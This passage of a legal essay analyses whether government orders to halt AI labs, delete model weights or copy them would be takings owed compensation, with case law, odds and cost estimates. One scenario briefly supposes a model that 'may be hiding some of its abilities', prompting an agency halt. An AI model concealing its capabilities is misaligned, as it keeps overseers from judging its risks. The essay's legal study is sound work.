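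Congress could reduce its risk by restricting what labs sell instead of what they own. In December 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought a takings claim against a much milder law, which makes developers publish general information about their training data. LawAI's commentary on the suit notes that a state may set conditions for companies to take part in its market, sometimes including the disclosure of trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that it threatened any secrets, and Musser reports that xAI has appealed. A court would probably apply *Penn Central* to a ban on offering a service, and *TakeTok* argues that under that test the government owes nothing for banning foreign web services. A law of this kind would leave this lab with its weights and 99 percent of its value, judged by the model's cost.

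If Congress insists on deletion, the lab has perhaps a two in five chance of being paid, and the case might well reach the Supreme Court. For a model trained after the ban, the chance of payment is close to zero.

### An agency halts the lab while it investigates

Next, suppose an agency hears that the model may be hiding some of its abilities. It orders the lab to stop running or training any of its models until investigators finish, but deletes nothing.

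If the halt lasts ten days, the lab has almost no chance of payment. If a leading model stays useful for about six months, ten days is roughly an eighteenth of that time. An eighteenth of $2 billion is about $110 million, or 0.06 percent of the company's value. The Fable 5 suspension lasted longer and would probably not have been a taking either.

After two years the weights would still be on the drives, but the model would be obsolete and the lab would have lost most or all of its $2 billion. Because the order also covers training and the older models, customers and researchers would leave and the rest of the business would lose value too. Comparing the loss with the value of the whole company would then start to help the lab. If the company's value fell from $200 billion to $50 billion, it would have lost 75 percent.

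That still might not be enough. Mugler lost about as large a share of his brewery's value and got no compensation. The gold mines in *Central Eureka* stayed shut for more than two years, and the ban on building in *Tahoe-Sierra* lasted 32 months. The lab's best answer is that an investigation justifies a halt only while somebody is still investigating. If the agency finished its tests in six weeks and then left the order in place for two years, a court should be much less patient than if the lab had withheld records or kept changing the model. It would also matter whether the agency let the lab restart its older models once nobody suspected them.

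The lab might cite the Federal Circuit's *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024), which held that landlords could sue for a physical taking over an eviction ban that was also temporary, lasting most of a year. But that ban forced landlords to keep nonpaying tenants in their buildings, whereas an ordinary halt puts nobody in the lab's building. The comparison would be stronger if the agency moved its own staff into the data center and used the lab's chips for two years. The government would call that an inspection, which *Cedar Point* partly exempts, but inspectors do not usually need to take over the machines for so long.

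A lab halted for two years might have a one-in-four chance of winning compensation. The chance would fall if the investigation found a serious danger, because the government could then defend the later months of the halt as nuisance abatement. Even if the investigation found the model safe, the lab would not be guaranteed payment, since the agency may have had good reason for suspicion at the start.

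### The government keeps a copy and deletes the lab's

The lab's case is strongest in the last situation, where officials copy the weights to a government data center, delete the lab's three copies, and use the model for military planning. In *Caltex*, Chief Justice Vinson stressed that the terminals were "destroyed, not appropriated for subsequent use" (quoted in Oregon State University's *The Takings Clause*). Here the government has appropriated the model and is using it, as the Army used the steamboats in *Russell*.

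The government's best reply is to treat copying and deletion as separate acts. It would offer a license fee for its own copy and argue that it owes nothing for the deleted ones because the model was too dangerous for a private company to hold. It made a similar distinction in Manila, where it paid for the fuel but not the terminals. The license fee could be much smaller than compensation for the deletion, because a lab that has no copy left loses the whole asset, while one that keeps its model loses little if the government runs a private copy and no competitor gains anything.

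But by running the model, the government would show that someone can hold it safely, and the lab would ask why it could not do the same with better security. The government might answer that it keeps plutonium itself but restricts who else can have it, and that a military site may be far more secure than the lab's data center. A judge would want to know whether officials had offered the lab a chance to meet the same security standard.

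The purpose of the copy matters most. If prosecutors seal it as evidence and nobody runs it, the government can cite *AmeriSource*. If scientists study it only to learn how to stop similar models, the government has a decent argument that the copy is part of its safety work. But the government is plainly using the copy if it plans a military campaign with it.

In the planning case, there is perhaps an 80% chance that the government would have to pay, but the amount is harder to predict. The government would argue that a model no company may lawfully run has almost no market value. The lab would answer that the government cannot ban everyone else from using the model and then cite the resulting low price. If a court agreed with the lab, it would still have to estimate what buyers would have paid before the government acted. That could be well above $2 billion for a successful model, or well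 below it if buyers already knew about a serious danger.

### What a lab could argue without asking for money

Most labs would rather keep a model than be paid for it, and some arguments for keeping it don't depend on the Takings Clause. The lab can first argue that no statute lets the agency give the order. Mark and Scher concluded in 2025 that no federal agency had the power to license AI models or approve their release, and courts now expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher also doubted that a president could use the Defense Production Act, which exists to secure supplies for national defense, to stop companies from releasing models. The argument that the order lacks statutory authority would be strongest against the agency's halt and would fail against a clear act of Congress.

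A lab that wins on this point may still have a claim for compensation. The Federal Circuit let the landlords in *Darby* seek compensation even though another court had already struck down the eviction ban. The government chose not to ask the Supreme Court to review the Federal Circuit's decision, according to the California Apartment Association's *Federal government declines Supreme Court review in Darby*. A lab could therefore ask one court to cancel the order and another to award compensation for the harm the order had already done. The compensation claim would be weaker if Congress had expressly forbidden the order, since officials who defy a statute are not carrying out a task that Congress gave them.

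The lab can also demand a fair hearing. The Constitution forbids the government to take away property without due process, and courts decide how much process an owner should get by considering how much the owner stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and whether a better procedure would prevent it, and how much that procedure would burden the government. In *Bell v. Burson*, the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend uninsured drivers' licenses after accidents without first considering whether the drivers might be at fault. Mark and Scher think that an AI lab might likewise be entitled to a hearing before it loses a license, but that courts would let the government act first if the danger was imminent.

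That exception would easily cover a ten-day halt. It should rarely cover deletion, because deletion is permanent, the tests may be wrong, and the government can safely wait once someone has sealed the weights. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka has already objected that Anthropic had no formal findings to contest when the government restricted Fable 5.

A lab that wins this argument gets a hearing, but the government may return with better evidence and still delete the model. If officials have already deleted the last copy, a hearing cannot restore it. The lab's lawyers should therefore first ask a judge to preserve one sealed copy until the case is over, and argue about compensation later.
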